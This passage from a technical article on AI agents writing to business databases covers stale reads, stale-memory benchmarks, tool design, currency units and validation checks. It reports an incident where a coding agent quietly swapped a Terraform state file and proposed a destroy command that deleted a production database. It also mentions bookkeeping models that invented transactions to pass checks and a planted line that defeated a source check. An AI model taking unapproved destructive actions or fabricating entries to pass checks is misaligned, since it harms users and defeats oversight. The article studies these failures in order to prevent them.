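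Businesses also run agents in parallel, which adds more writers. Yang and colleagues cite a coding system called CAID, which scored 63.3% when each agent had its own copy of the files. When the agents shared one copy, it scored 55.5%, slightly below the 57.2% scored by a single agent. These agents were editing program files, so the result may not carry over to database rows, where writes are smaller.

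### The chance that a record changes

A simple model shows how much the length of the gap matters. Suppose other writers change a record at an average rate λ, and the agent waits for a time t between its read and its write. Divide t into n short slices. The chance of a change in any one slice is about λt/n, so the chance of no change in any of them is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−λt). The chance of at least one change is therefore

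P = 1 − e^(−λt)

If other workers change item A-204 six times an hour, λ is 0.1 per minute, and the formula gives these results:

| Time between read and write | λt | Chance of at least one change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds, for an ordinary program | 0.000017 | 0.0017% |
| 30 seconds, for an agent that reasons first | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 10 minutes, for an agent on a long task | 1 | 63% |
| 30 minutes, for an agent that waits for approval | 3 | 95% |

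For short gaps the chance is close to λt, so halving the gap roughly halves the risk. Over 2,000 writes a day to items as busy as this one, the ordinary program would work from a stale value about once a month, and the agent that takes 30 seconds would do so about 98 times a day. These figures depend on the assumed rate. For a record that changes twice a year, even a long wait carries little risk. A business can estimate λ for its own records by counting changes in its logs.

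The formula assumes that changes arrive independently of one another, at a constant rate, and independently of what the agent is doing, which is often untrue. If the six changes all come within one minute of each hour, an agent that starts at a random moment will usually avoid them, and the formula overstates the risk. More worryingly, the formula understates the risk when records tend to change while the agent is working on them. For example, a customer's complaint about an order may lead both an agent and an employee to open it at once.

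The formula also counts changes that don't matter, so the chance of a change is higher than the chance of a wrong value, sometimes much higher. If a colleague corrects the description of A-204, for example, the agent's new stock figure is still right. *CoAgent* (2026), which studies agents that share files and other data, argues that most changes to data an agent has read are harmless, because they don't affect anything the agent's plan relies on. Its example is a colleague adding a line to a log that the agent had scanned.

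### Values that are old before the agent uses them

A baseline read from a lagging replica is already out of date, and a second read from the same replica can return the same old value. A cache, which stores recent answers to save time, can keep returning an old value for minutes. In the formula, t is counted from when the copy last matched the main database, so it includes any lag as well as the agent's own delay.

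Values can also become outdated while they are in the agent's context. A price the agent read an hour ago looks the same as one it read a second ago, unless the developer has added the time of each read. Many agents also keep a memory, a store of notes they search in later sessions, which can accumulate several versions of the same fact.

In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) tested whether a search finds the current version of a fact when outdated versions are also stored. He used 892 public facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rode for, and stored each version as a separate statement. On the 468 facts he kept for testing, a search that ranked statements by similarity of meaning put an outdated version first 53% of the time. This is about what one would expect, because "the stock of A-204 is 40" and "the stock of A-204 is 30" match a question about the stock equally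 well.

Sorting the two best matches by date put the current version first in 92.5% of cases, up from 46.4%, but the results given to the model still included old versions. After sorting, correct answers from Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model, fell from 55.8% to 32.9%. GLM-4.6, another open model, improved only from 61.1% to 67.7%. When Murshed showed the year beside each statement, both models were right about 95% of the time.

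Putting a date beside every stored value takes little work, and these results are a good reason to do it. However, Murshed tested only two models with one form of prompt, and in his main test the newest stored statement was always the current one. A stock level can change after the agent's latest note. The note may list 40 units when the shop has sold ten since, and only a fresh read of the database would show the change.

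*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined a subtler case, in which a new fact makes an old one invalid without mentioning it. For example, a user who cycles to work every day says months later that he has broken his leg, and then asks for help planning his commute. The benchmark has 400 such scenarios. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 15.7%.

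Where the new remark concerned the same fact as the old one, such as the user's home city, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the old fact as outdated in 92% of direct questions. When a request took the old fact for granted, the model rejected the assumption only 30% of the time. Chao and colleagues tested conversations about daily life, so these percentages may not hold for database writes. But people often give agents instructions that assume an outdated fact. For example, a manager may write "we have 40 of A-204, take off the 5 we sold" when the stock count is no longer 40.

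Retrieving the new information often doesn't prevent a wrong answer. The memory system LightMem retrieved the new remark for 77.5% of the direct questions but still answered 56% of those incorrectly. Chao and colleagues then built a system that decides whether old notes are still valid as soon as new information arrives. With the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, it raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68%. They designed both the system and the benchmark, so another group should repeat the test.

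### Whether agents look again

An agent could avoid many of these errors by rereading the record just before it writes. The record could still change in the short gap between the reread and the write, but the 4.9% would fall to a fraction of a percent. However, models don't reliably reread when they should.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, asked people to read conversations between a user and an agent and judge whether the agent should call its tool again or answer from what it already had. They varied the time since the last message and kept the 3,016 cases on which people clearly agreed. They scored each model by averaging how often it made a call when people wanted one and how often it refrained when people didn't, so guessing gives 50%.

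Without timestamps, the models did about as well as guessing, partly because nothing in the text showed how much time had passed. With timestamps, no model scored above 65%. Instructions in the prompt helped most models only a little, while training on examples worked better. The test used 2025 models and covered decisions to look something up, not database writes.

Newer evidence comes from Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, who tested agents in a simulated workplace where records change during a task. In one task, the agent had to book a clinic appointment that fitted the user's calendar and emails. It first saw the location of a session. When it later opened the booking form, the software changed that location in the database without announcing it. Claude Opus 5 attempted 16 such bookings under each of three conditions:

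| What the agent saw before confirming | Correct bookings |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to check the session, with a link | 2 of 16 |
| The same reminder and link, with the current location | 15 of 16 |

The agent followed the link in only one of the 16 runs where it received a reminder without the location. The difference between giving a reminder and displaying the location remained statistically significant after correction for all the tests in the study. A developer can apply this by showing the agent the current value at confirmation rather than asking it to check.

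Nobody had told the agent that the session might move, so it would be unfair to say that it ignored the change. The limit of 48 actions per task may also have mattered, since following a link uses up actions, unlike reading a displayed value. Kadu and colleagues ran each booking only once under each condition.

### A write that depends on a second record

Sometimes the record that the agent updates hasn't changed at all. In another of Kadu and colleagues' tasks, the agent approves an insurance claim, and the correct amount is

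approved = min(claimed − deductible, current limit)

Suppose a customer claims €1,000 on a policy with a €100 deductible (the part of the loss that the customer pays) and a €1,000 limit. The agent should approve €900. If the insurer lowers the limit to €600 after the agent has read the policy, the right amount is €600, but the agent will still write €900. A version check on the claim would pass, because the change happened in the policy and the database has no record that the €900 depended on the limit.

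The risk also rises when a write depends on several records. If the records change independently, their rates add, so for five records that each change as often as A-204, the combined λ is 0.5 per minute. The chance that at least one of them changes within 30 seconds is 22%.

Kadu and colleagues changed the policy limit during each of ten claims. Claude Opus 5 looked up the policy again every time and approved all ten correctly. Claude Sonnet 5 used the old limit in nine. When the approval page displayed the current policy, Sonnet got nine right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got five right, up from none. The samples were too small for much confidence, and neither improvement was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

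Opus 5 rechecked every policy in the insurance task, which is odd because it had failed every unaided clinic booking. The difference may come from the instructions. Those for the insurance task referred to the policy in force at the time of approval, which suggests that the policy might change, while those for the clinic task included nothing similar. Kadu and colleagues mention this difference in wording but didn't test its effect. If it is the reason, careful wording could prevent some errors with little effort, though relying on it would be risky because the reminder in the clinic task failed.

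The second record may also reach the writing agent through another agent. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes a system in which one agent reads and sorts cases and others act on its decisions. The software checked for conflicting changes only when an agent committed a write. The sorting agent wrote nothing, so the software did not check whether its reads were still current. In 3% of its sessions, a decision reached the other agents without such a check. The preprint presents the 3% as a result from one pilot, not as a general rate.

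### Approval based on an outdated picture

Many businesses require a person to approve an agent's important writes. This can catch wrong prices, but it also adds minutes or hours between the agent's read and its write. A manager who sees the proposal "set the stock of A-204 to 35" can confirm that 40 − 5 is 35. Unless the screen also shows the current stock, she can't know that it has changed since the agent read 40.

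The best-documented example has the same timing, though it is a deletion rather than a wrong value. Alexey Grigorev, founder of the online school DataTalks.Club, described it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, a post in his newsletter, alexeyondata. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a *state file* listing the resources it manages.

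On 26 February 2026, Grigorev was working on a new laptop and had left the state file on his old computer. With no state file, Terraform treated the school's existing infrastructure as missing and began to create it again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process, and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

While the agent was doing this, Grigorev copied an archive containing the old state file to the new laptop and pointed the agent to it so that it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the older one, which listed the real production system. The agent then proposed running `terraform destroy` because this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. That seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let it go ahead.

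The command deleted the production database and its automatic snapshots. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and course results, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account, and used it to restore the database 24 hours after the deletion.

Grigorev's understanding of the state file was out of date when he agreed to the command. He believed that the file covered only the duplicates, which was true until the agent replaced it with an older one. In an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said that he hadn't been aware of the swap at the time. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, call the older file "stale", but it described the production system accurately enough for Terraform to find and delete that system.

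Fortune (2026) traced the incident to the set-up mistake on the new laptop. That mistake started it, but the later swap made the approval dangerous. Grigorev blames himself for relying too heavily on the agent and points out that it had initially advised him to keep the new project separate from the school's infrastructure.

He now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. He has also moved the state file to shared storage so that he can't leave it behind when he changes laptops. The shared storage matters as much as the review, because reviewing a plan is useful only if the command then runs against the same state.

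## Designing writes so that the model supplies fewer values

The shop's tool, `update_item`, takes the final price and stock level, although the instruction contained only "8%" and "5 units". A better tool would take those two numbers and let ordinary software calculate the final values. Most ways of doing this come from standard database engineering, and researchers have tested few of them on agents that write to databases.

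### Relative writes

An *absolute write* sets a field to a stated value, such as `stock = 35`. A *relative write* tells the database to change the current value by an amount:

```sql
UPDATE items
SET stock = stock - 5, version = version + 1
WHERE item_id = 'A-204';
```

If another worker has sold 10 units since the agent read the record, the database correctly stores 25, because it subtracts 5 from the current 30 and not from the agent's outdated 40. If two such statements arrive together, PostgreSQL by default makes the second wait for the first and then applies the second to the new value.

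This works only if the other worker also uses relative writes. A shop that changes its agent's tools but not its till software can still lose updates, because an absolute write from the till will erase the agent's deduction.

Relative writes are also dangerous to repeat. If the connection fails after the database commits but before the handler receives the reply, the handler may send the statement again, and the stock falls to 20 instead of 25. Relative writes therefore need protection against duplicates, such as a unique identifier for each request. Repeating an absolute write straight away is safer because it stores the same number again.

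Relative writes suit quantities that accumulate changes, like stock and balances, but not a stocktake, where somebody has counted 32 units and the field should be set to 32. If a manager and an agent both act on the same instruction to raise a price by 8%, two relative writes take it from 1250 to 1458 instead of 1350. And if the agent types 15 instead of 5, the database will subtract 15.

The case for relative writes rests on this reasoning and their long use in ordinary software, not on measurements of how many wrong values they prevent when a language model writes to the database.

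### Letting software calculate

The database can also calculate the price:

```sql
SET unit_price_cents = round(unit_price_cents * 1.08)
```

The model now supplies only the percentage, so it can't miscopy the 1250 or add a zero to the result. It also can't take 8% of the discounted price by mistake, because the formula names the field. The developer chooses the rounding rule once, so an item at 1285 cents always rises to 1388.

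A wrong percentage still gets through, and the model can also send the right percentage in the wrong format. If the tool expects 8 and the model sends 0.08, the price rises by one cent, to 1251. If the tool expects 0.08 and the model sends 8, the price is multiplied by nine, to 11250. Naming the argument `increase_percent` should help, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will use the right format.

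Developers can't write a formula for every calculation in advance. An alternative is to let the model write a short program that calls the tools itself:

```python
item = get_item("A-204")
new_price = round(item["unit_price_cents"] * 1.08)
update_item("A-204", unit_price_cents=new_price)
```

In the version of this that Anthropic documents, the program pauses at each tool call and continues when the result arrives, and the intermediate results don't enter the model's context. The model never types the old price or the new one. The time between the read and the write is also shorter, because the model doesn't generate anything in between.

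*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared tool calls written as code with ordinary structured calls on 309 tasks from a standard benchmark. With code, 11 of 14 models did at least as well, and GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 72.2% to 82.8%. Three older OpenAI models lost between 20 and 27 points because they wrote line breaks in a form that Python rejects. These failures are fairly safe because a program that can't start writes nothing to the database.

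However, the functions in this test only recorded their arguments, and in chains of calls the model had to work out the intermediate values itself. The results show that recent models can usually call tools from code without losing accuracy, but not how many copying errors code prevents.

Running the code avoids the mistakes a model can make when it predicts what the code would return. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) examined such predictions and found mistakes in arithmetic, type conversion and counting the items in a list.

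Running code doesn't correct a bad assumption. *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold* (Chen and Arifuzzaman) gives the example of a file that lists all the companies in a share index on one line per date. A program that takes only the first company from each line would produce a normal-looking table that follows one share instead of the index. The hidden problems in the paper's benchmark of data-preparation tasks also include unconverted units.

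Asking about such problems before the work starts seems to help. When Chen and Arifuzzaman added that step to the agent's routine, the rate at which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, reported hidden problems rose from 0.74 to 0.90. Having the model criticise and redo its work afterwards contributed only about 6% of the improvement in its task scores. A warning about a unit is useful only if someone reads it before the write or the software halts when the warning appears.

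### Passing a reference instead of retyping

Sometimes the agent has to move a result from one tool to another, for example when it reprices a whole catalogue. The handler can save the new prices under a name such as `prices_17`, and the agent passes that name to the write tool. The software looks up the prices, so the model copies one short name instead of several hundred numbers.

Retyping is least reliable for long lists. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked 11 open models to copy lists of decimal numbers into a Python program. The program contained every number exactly in 41% of the runs with 100 numbers, but in none of the 4,400 runs with 300 or 500. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, copied all 100 numbers every time, but on average only 74% of the 300 and 36% of the 500.

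Some decline is inevitable. If a model copies each number correctly with probability q, and the errors are independent, it copies all N correctly with probability

P = q^N

With q = 0.999, the chance of copying every number correctly is 90% for 100 numbers and 61% for 500. The measured decline was much steeper, and 45% of the runs with 300 numbers contained none of the numbers. But the task was unusually hard because each number had 28 digits, and a limit on output length may have cut some answers short. A four-digit price is far easier to copy, so these figures are weak evidence about single writes.

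*Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (Cheng, Weber and colleagues, 2025) describes Nightjar, a system that lets a model change a program's data in place. In one test, the model had to carry out six requests on a network of 25 research papers, such as recording that paper 5 cites paper 14. The pass rate was 33% when the model had to return the whole updated network and 83% when it used Nightjar, but the average time rose from 31 seconds to 77 with Nightjar.

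Over a wider set of 25 programs the advantage was much smaller:

| How the model worked with the program's data | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Returned new values as text | 78% | 74% |
| Same, with a separate code interpreter | 66% | 72% |
| Changed the data in place with Nightjar | 85% | 78% |

The separate interpreter didn't help, possibly because it had no access to the program's data and the model still had to pass values back and forth as text. Nightjar also works in several steps, while the plain version called the model once, so some of the gain could come from the extra steps. Both models date from 2025. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) takes the idea further with a framework in which the model works on live objects in a program.

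References have a drawback if they hide the value from the model. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) tested agents that ran a chemistry simulator whose reports could exceed 800,000 characters. Some agents received the report's text cut to a fixed length. Others received a table of contents and looked up the lines they wanted. Both groups calculated the correct value about equally often, but the agents with the table of contents gave it as their answer less often. For a single price, the handler can avoid this problem by returning the reference and the number together.

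A reference can also point to the wrong data. If the agent passes `prices_16`, and that name refers to last month's prices, the software will copy those prices exactly. According to *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026), a wrongly chosen record carries over into later steps, and locking the agent to its first choice made the problem up to 8.5 times worse. A second, cheap model call to check the choice reduced the problem by 79%.

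### Narrow tools and partial updates

An agent that can run any SQL can omit the `WHERE` clause and set the price of every item in the shop to 1350. A tool called `deduct_units_sold`, which takes an item and a number of units, makes that mistake impossible. The developer writes the relative update once, inside the tool, and the model can't use it to change a price or set the stock to an arbitrary figure. The model can still supply the wrong item or the wrong number of units.

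Bogliolo (2026), in *From SQL Generation to Tool Selection*, tested narrow tools with four small open models on a sample film-rental database. With answers scored from 0 to 1, models that wrote their own SQL averaged 0.67, while models given tools built around the questions that staff ask averaged 0.94. Models given tools that did little more than look up rows averaged only 0.61.

The low score of the simple lookup tools matters here because `update_item` is much like them. It stops the model from writing SQL, but the model must still apply the business rules. In Bogliolo's database, a rental is overdue only if the allowed time has passed, but models that wrote SQL often checked only that the customer hadn't returned the film. The better tools had this rule built in. They also accepted customers' names, so the model didn't have to find an identifier.

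All 17 of Bogliolo's tasks involved reading data, so the evidence for writes is indirect. He also wrote the software and tested the better tools on the same tasks he had designed them for. In practice, users will make requests that no tool covers. Bogliolo would send those to an engineer to add a new tool, which is sensible but slow.

A developer also shouldn't count on the agent to notice a wrong argument once the tool has accepted it. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced one argument in an agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid one. In 286 cases this turned a correct outcome into a wrong one, and in 157 of those the agent never repeated the call with the right argument.

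A simpler improvement to `update_item` is to make the price and stock optional and have the handler update only the fields in the call. An agent that raises a price can then leave out the stock instead of resetting it to an old value of 40. If the handler fills in a default for a missing argument instead of leaving the field unchanged, it will produce the kind of wrong category that agents left in EntCollabBench.

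Partial updates can go wrong when two fields belong together. Suppose the shop stores a price and a currency, and a colleague changes an item from 1250 euro cents to 2000 yen while the agent is working. If the agent then updates only the amount, to 1350, the item costs ¥1,350, which neither of them intended. The tool should therefore require both fields. This is engineering advice, and the closest measurement is Nightjar's success in changing one entry of a network instead of rewriting all of it.

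### Stating the unit

Payment companies have had to deal with units for years. Stripe's *Supported currencies* tells developers to send amounts in the currency's smallest unit, so 1000 means $10. The yen has no smaller unit, and 10 means ¥10. In general, the number to send is

a = m × 10^e

where m is the ordinary amount and e is the number of decimal places. For the euro e is 2, for the yen it is 0, and according to the payment provider Datatrans it is 3 for the Kuwaiti dinar.

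Payment providers disagree about how many decimals some currencies have. Stripe treats the Icelandic króna as having two, for compatibility with older software, although nobody can charge a fraction of a króna. Datatrans treats it as having no decimals.

| Amount to charge | Number to send to Stripe | Number to send to Datatrans |
|---|---|---|
| €12.50 | 1250 | 1250 |
| ¥1,000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| 5,000 Icelandic krónur | 500000 | 5000 |
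| 5,000 Ugandan shillings | 500000 | 5000 |

A model that applies Datatrans's rule to Stripe would charge an Icelandic customer a hundredth of the price. Stripe also lists the Ugandan shilling among its currencies without decimals, but explains further down the page that developers must multiply shilling amounts by 100 anyway. A model or a person could easily miss that.

Making the currency part of the argument helps somewhat. Square's *Working with Monetary Amounts* describes an object that represents $4.00 as an amount of 400 with the code USD. The amount is still in cents, so a model that sends 4 with USD specifies four cents. A safer tool for an agent would accept the amount as it appears in the source, such as "13.50" with "EUR", and have software convert it. The handler would then have a record of the unit the agent meant, which the database lacked earlier. If the agent misread the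 currency in the source, the conversion would still store the wrong amount.

Oro makes software for online shops, and its *Stripe Amount Format* describes separate converters for the forint, the króna and other exceptions. Such code can also be wrong. CoachRx, a company whose customers sell coaching online, warns that yen prices created before a fix in 2026 may appear at 100 times the expected amount. The fix corrected new prices, but customers had to re-create the old ones. Still, a developer can find and repair a faulty converter, and nobody can do the same for a model that converts correctly most of the time. Nobody seems to have measured how much explicit units reduce agents' errors.

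### Allowing "unknown"

For an employee with no tax number on file, a tool could accept an empty value with a short reason, such as "not on the form", instead of requiring a number. The database also has to accept the empty value, or the handler has to hold the record until somebody supplies the number. Otherwise the placeholder 12 345 678 901 will end up in the database again.

This removes the pressure to invent a value, but models also act without the facts when nothing forces them to. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) took 43 tasks that called for a single action and made one decisive record unavailable. Agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash still acted in about half the runs. Warning them that missing evidence doesn't make an action safe had no clear effect.

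The same work tested ten combinations of model and agent software, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When agents had gathered all the required evidence before a single action, nine of the ten combinations succeeded in at least 93% of cases, and the tenth in 83%. But in between 37% and 67% of the runs with an action, the agent acted too early.

Lin, Cao and colleagues didn't test a field that permits "unknown", so we can only guess how it affects invented values. It probably helps most when the model has already looked for the value and failed to find it. It could also make some models search less thoroughly, so a business should count how many of the "unknown" entries had an answer in the documents.

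## Checking a proposed value before it is written

Even a well-designed tool leaves some values to the model, such as the item, the percentage or the whole price of a new product. Ordinary software can test those values after the model makes the call and before the handler sends any SQL. The simplest tests need only the value itself. Others need the old record, similar records or the source document, and the most demanding need another model or a person.

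Statistical offices have long used such tests, because companies make mistakes on survey forms too. *Data editing* (Hoogland, van der Loo and colleagues, 2011), a manual for Statistics Netherlands, distinguishes hard rules from soft rules. Breaking a hard rule proves that the data contain an error, while breaking a soft rule only makes an error likely. In the shop, a negative stock breaks a hard rule and a tenfold price rise breaks a soft one. Software can safely refuse every write that breaks a hard rule. If it also refuses every write that breaks a soft rule, it will refuse some correct writes. Refusing a correct write is called a *benign block*.

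### Type, range and unit

The shop stores prices in whole cents, but an integer column doesn't always reject a price of 13.50. If the handler puts 13.50 into the SQL statement as a number, PostgreSQL rounds it to 14 and stores it without an error, so the item is priced at 14 cents. If the handler sends 13.50 as quoted text instead, PostgreSQL rejects it because the text isn't a valid integer.

A safer handler checks that the value is a whole number before it builds the statement. This check rejects 13.50, but if the new price were €13.00, the agent might send 13, which would pass.

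Range tests are just as easy to run and just as limited for prices, since a ceiling low enough to stop 13500 would also stop expensive goods. Zero needs particular care because a stock of 0 could mean that the shop has sold out or that the agent found no figure. The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, advises statisticians whose permitted range includes zero to check that nobody has entered it to mean "missing".

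Software can check a unit only if the tool call states one. If the tool accepts "13.50" and "EUR", the handler can compare the currency with the item's, convert the amount, and confirm that the result matches the original text. The last check is useful because conversion code can also fail. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that collects measurements from scientific papers. An early version changed the unit label on some values without changing the numbers. Comparing stored numbers with their source text also revealed values that were wrong by a factor of 100.

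### Comparison with the old value

For most updates, the old value is the best cheap evidence about the new one. A simple test measures the size of the change as

d = |log₁₀(new / old)|

and flags the write if d exceeds a threshold. The logarithm treats rises and falls alike, so a tenfold increase and a tenfold decrease both give 1. A threshold of 0.5 flags any change by more than a factor of about 3.2.

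| Proposed value | Old value | d | Result with a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 1350 (correct) | 1250 | 0.03 | Passes |
| Price 13500 (extra zero) | 1250 | 1.03 | Flagged |
| Price 13.50 (euros) | 1250 | 1.97 | Flagged |
| Price 1340 (wrong calculation) | 1250 | 0.03 | Passes |
| Stock 35 (stale baseline) | 40 | 0.06 | Passes |

The test easily catches both large errors, which no type or range rule could do reliably. It misses the price of 1340 because the error is smaller than many legitimate price changes. It also misses the stock of 35, and would miss it even if the handler compared it with the true current stock of 30, which gives 0.07. Only a check on whether the record has changed can detect the stock error.

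The check takes the absolute base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the new value to the old one and blocks the write if the result exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more errors but blocks more correct writes. Entering a weight in pounds in a kilogram field gives 0.34, so a threshold of 0.3 would catch it. But that threshold would also block a half-price sale, which gives 0.301, and the shop would have to approve every sale item by hand. A 90% discount gives exactly 1, the same as a dropped zero. Dollars entered as euros will pass at any practical threshold.

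The test also fails when the old value is zero, such as when the shop restocks a sold-out item. Worse, it relies on the old value being right. If an earlier mistake left 13500 in the record and an agent proposes the correct 1350, d is 1 and the test blocks the correction.

A *trigger* can make this comparison, which an ordinary constraint can't. It is a small program that the database runs when a row changes, with access to both the old and new values. Lin and colleagues would put rules that must always hold into constraints and triggers, and keep rules too complicated for them in tested code that the agent calls as a tool. A trigger checks writes from every source, including the till and any other agent. A soft rule is probably better placed in the handler, since a manager needs some way to approve the clearance sale.

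Shops can set the threshold from past data. *Statistical methods for developing ratio edit tolerances for economic data* recommends analysing past ratios to divide them into an acceptance region and an outlier region, and warns that some outliers are unusual but accurately recorded values. A shop could calculate d for last year's correct price changes and set the threshold just above nearly all of the resulting values.

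Flagging a fixed share of values is a poor way to find errors. UNECE (2008), a paper from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, describes a filter for price statistics that flags the highest and lowest 5% of price ratios. Such a filter flags about a tenth of the changes even on a day with no errors. According to the same paper, the UK stopped presuming that outliers were incorrect.

### Thousand errors

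Business surveys often ask for amounts in thousands of pounds or euros, and some companies report the full amount instead. Statisticians call this a *thousand error*. It is the same kind of unit confusion as entering euros in a field for cents. Hoogland and colleagues point out that it can noticeably distort a published total, but that errors of this kind are often easy to detect and correct automatically because many respondents make them in the same way.

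The rule in ONS's *Thousand Pound Correction in Python*, a guide from the UK's Office for National Statistics, compares each figure with the same company's previous one. It detects a thousand error if

L < new / previous < U

where L and U are limits that the user sets. In the guide's example they are 350 and 1350. A company that previously reported 60,000 now reports 50,000,000. The ratio is 833, so the software divides the new figure by 1,000 and records 50,000. It then divides every other sum of money on the form by 1,000 without testing it, on the assumption that whoever filled in the form made the same mistake throughout. If the company has no previous figure, the software can use a closely related one. If that is missing too, or the figure for comparison is zero, it makes no test.

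On the logarithmic scale, the limits are about 2.54 and 3.13. The rule therefore detects only changes of roughly a thousandfold, so a company that grows twentyfold in a year passes. The narrow band keeps false alarms down, but the rule misses every other kind of error.

A shop that stores prices in cents could adapt the rule to catch prices entered in euros by flagging any new price for which old / new is between 35 and 135. If the old price is 1250 and the new one is 13.50, the ratio is about 93. These limits are directly analogous to the ones in the guide, and the shop should adjust them to its own prices.

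Because unit confusion tends to repeat, a single detected case is a good reason to hold back the agent's other writes to that field. Correcting them automatically is riskier. Hoogland and colleagues warn that automatic correction can bias the results if it rests on a wrong assumption about the cause, and a live price affects customers immediately. The shop would do better to hold the write and show 1350 as a suggestion.

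### Comparison with similar records

A new item has no old price, but the shop may sell others like it. Suppose five similar items cost 1100, 1180, 1250, 1290 and 1400 cents. An outlier score shows how far a proposed price lies from the middle of this group, relative to the group's usual spread. Manoj and colleagues use

z = 0.6745 × (y − m) / max(MAD, δ)

Here y is the logarithm of the proposed value, and m is the median of the group's logarithms. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the group's logarithms from m. The constant 0.6745 makes z comparable to a number of standard deviations when the data follow a normal distribution. The software flags a value if z is above 3.5 or below −3.5.

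In the example, m is log₁₀(1250) = 3.097 and MAD is 0.025. A price of 1350 scores 0.9, 13500 scores about 28, and 13.50 scores about −53. The check flags prices above roughly 1690 cents or below roughly 930, so it would also flag a correct price of €20 for a luxury version.

The score uses medians because a few wrong values can distort a mean and a standard deviation. More than half of the group would have to be wrong to move the median far. The floor δ matters when the group hardly varies. If all five items cost 1250, the MAD is zero, and without a floor even a price of 1251 would look like an extreme outlier.

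If a flagged value differs from the median by a factor very close to a power of ten, a slip is the likely cause. Manoj and colleagues test whether the distance y − m falls within 0.12 of a whole number other than zero. For 13500 the distance is 1.03, which suggests dividing by 10 to get 1350. For 13.50 it is −1.97, which suggests multiplying by 100 to get the same value.

Manoj and colleagues tested this method on artificial data, where it restored 92% of such values to within 0.1 on the logarithmic scale. That tolerance allows an error of about 26%, which is acceptable for many scientific purposes but far too large for a price. The other 8% were different errors that happened to lie near a power of ten. Manoj and colleagues therefore store each correction as a proposal and keep the original value.

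The score is useless if the comparison group is wrong or too small. If two similar items are priced at 1250 and 13500, you can't tell from the prices alone which one is the mistake.

### Agreement between fields

Many business records contain the same information more than once, and a check can use the overlap. Suppose an invoice has two lines. The first is for 5 units at 1350 cents, a line total of 6750. The second line comes to 2000, so the invoice total is 8750. Two equations must hold:

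5 × 1350 = 6750

6750 + 2000 = 8750

If an agent writes a unit price of 13500 and changes nothing else, the upper equation fails and the lower one still holds, so the error must be in the price or the quantity. If the agent instead swaps two digits and writes 7650 as the line total, both equations fail, which suggests the error is in the line total, the only number that appears in both.

Statistical offices automate this reasoning. Hoogland and colleagues describe a method that looks for the fewest fields that must change for the record to satisfy every hard rule, and treats those fields as wrong.

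Manoj and colleagues tried the same idea in physics, using published measurements of two crystals, linked by sixteen equations. They corrupted one value at a time. The equations exposed eight of ten realistic errors, mostly by a wide margin, and the pattern of failures helped to locate the wrong value. They missed a 10% error and a swapped value that had little effect on the result. Measurement uncertainty hides small errors, a problem that invoices don't have apart from rounding.

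Checks that compare fields with one another can pass wrong values, because the agent may have produced all the numbers. Agreement between fields is good evidence only when at least one of them came from a source other than the agent. If the agent calculates the line total from a wrong unit price of 13500, it writes 67500 for the line and 69500 for the invoice, and the arithmetic is correct for both totals. In AccountingBench, the bookkeeping models passed reconciliation checks by inventing transactions.

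### Tracing a value to its source

A tool can require the agent to name the source of each value. For example, if the agent proposes 1250 and cites a line in the supplier's price list, the tool's handler opens the list and checks that 1250 appears in that line. Manoj and colleagues say this is the defence against hallucination that takes the least effort. In their latest run, the check held three values because the number wasn't in the cited text, but they did not confirm that any value was invented.

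A calculated value such as 1350 doesn't appear in any source, but the agent can cite its inputs, the 1250 in the record and the 8% in the instruction, and the handler can repeat the calculation. This catches the wrong price of 1340. It catches 1338, which comes from taking 8% of the discounted price, only if the developer has fixed the formula, because a formula the agent chose would give 1338 again. But if the developer has fixed the formula, there is little reason to let the model supply the result, so source checks are most useful for copied values.

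Even for those, finding the number in the text isn't enough. Manoj and colleagues found these errors in their data:

- A crystal's response to voltage was recorded as 110. The paper did contain "110", but as the name of the direction in which somebody had cut the sample. The true value was 15.5.
- A temperature of 5 kelvin came from the phrase "5 kV/cm", which describes an electric field.
- An index number, 1133, became the uncertainty of the measurement before it.

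The check should therefore cover the label and unit as well as the digits, and tie each value to a particular source. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) studied recordings of agents under attack. They found that one planted line of text defeated a simple source check in 94–99% of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Accepting a value only from the lookup meant to supply it prevented this without adding false alarms. The same precaution should help with accidental errors, since 1250 may appear several times in a context with forty prices.

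A source check can't show that the source was the right one to use. The expired tax certificate in FinBalance would pass, and so would a stock count of 40 from an old read.

### Review by another model or a person

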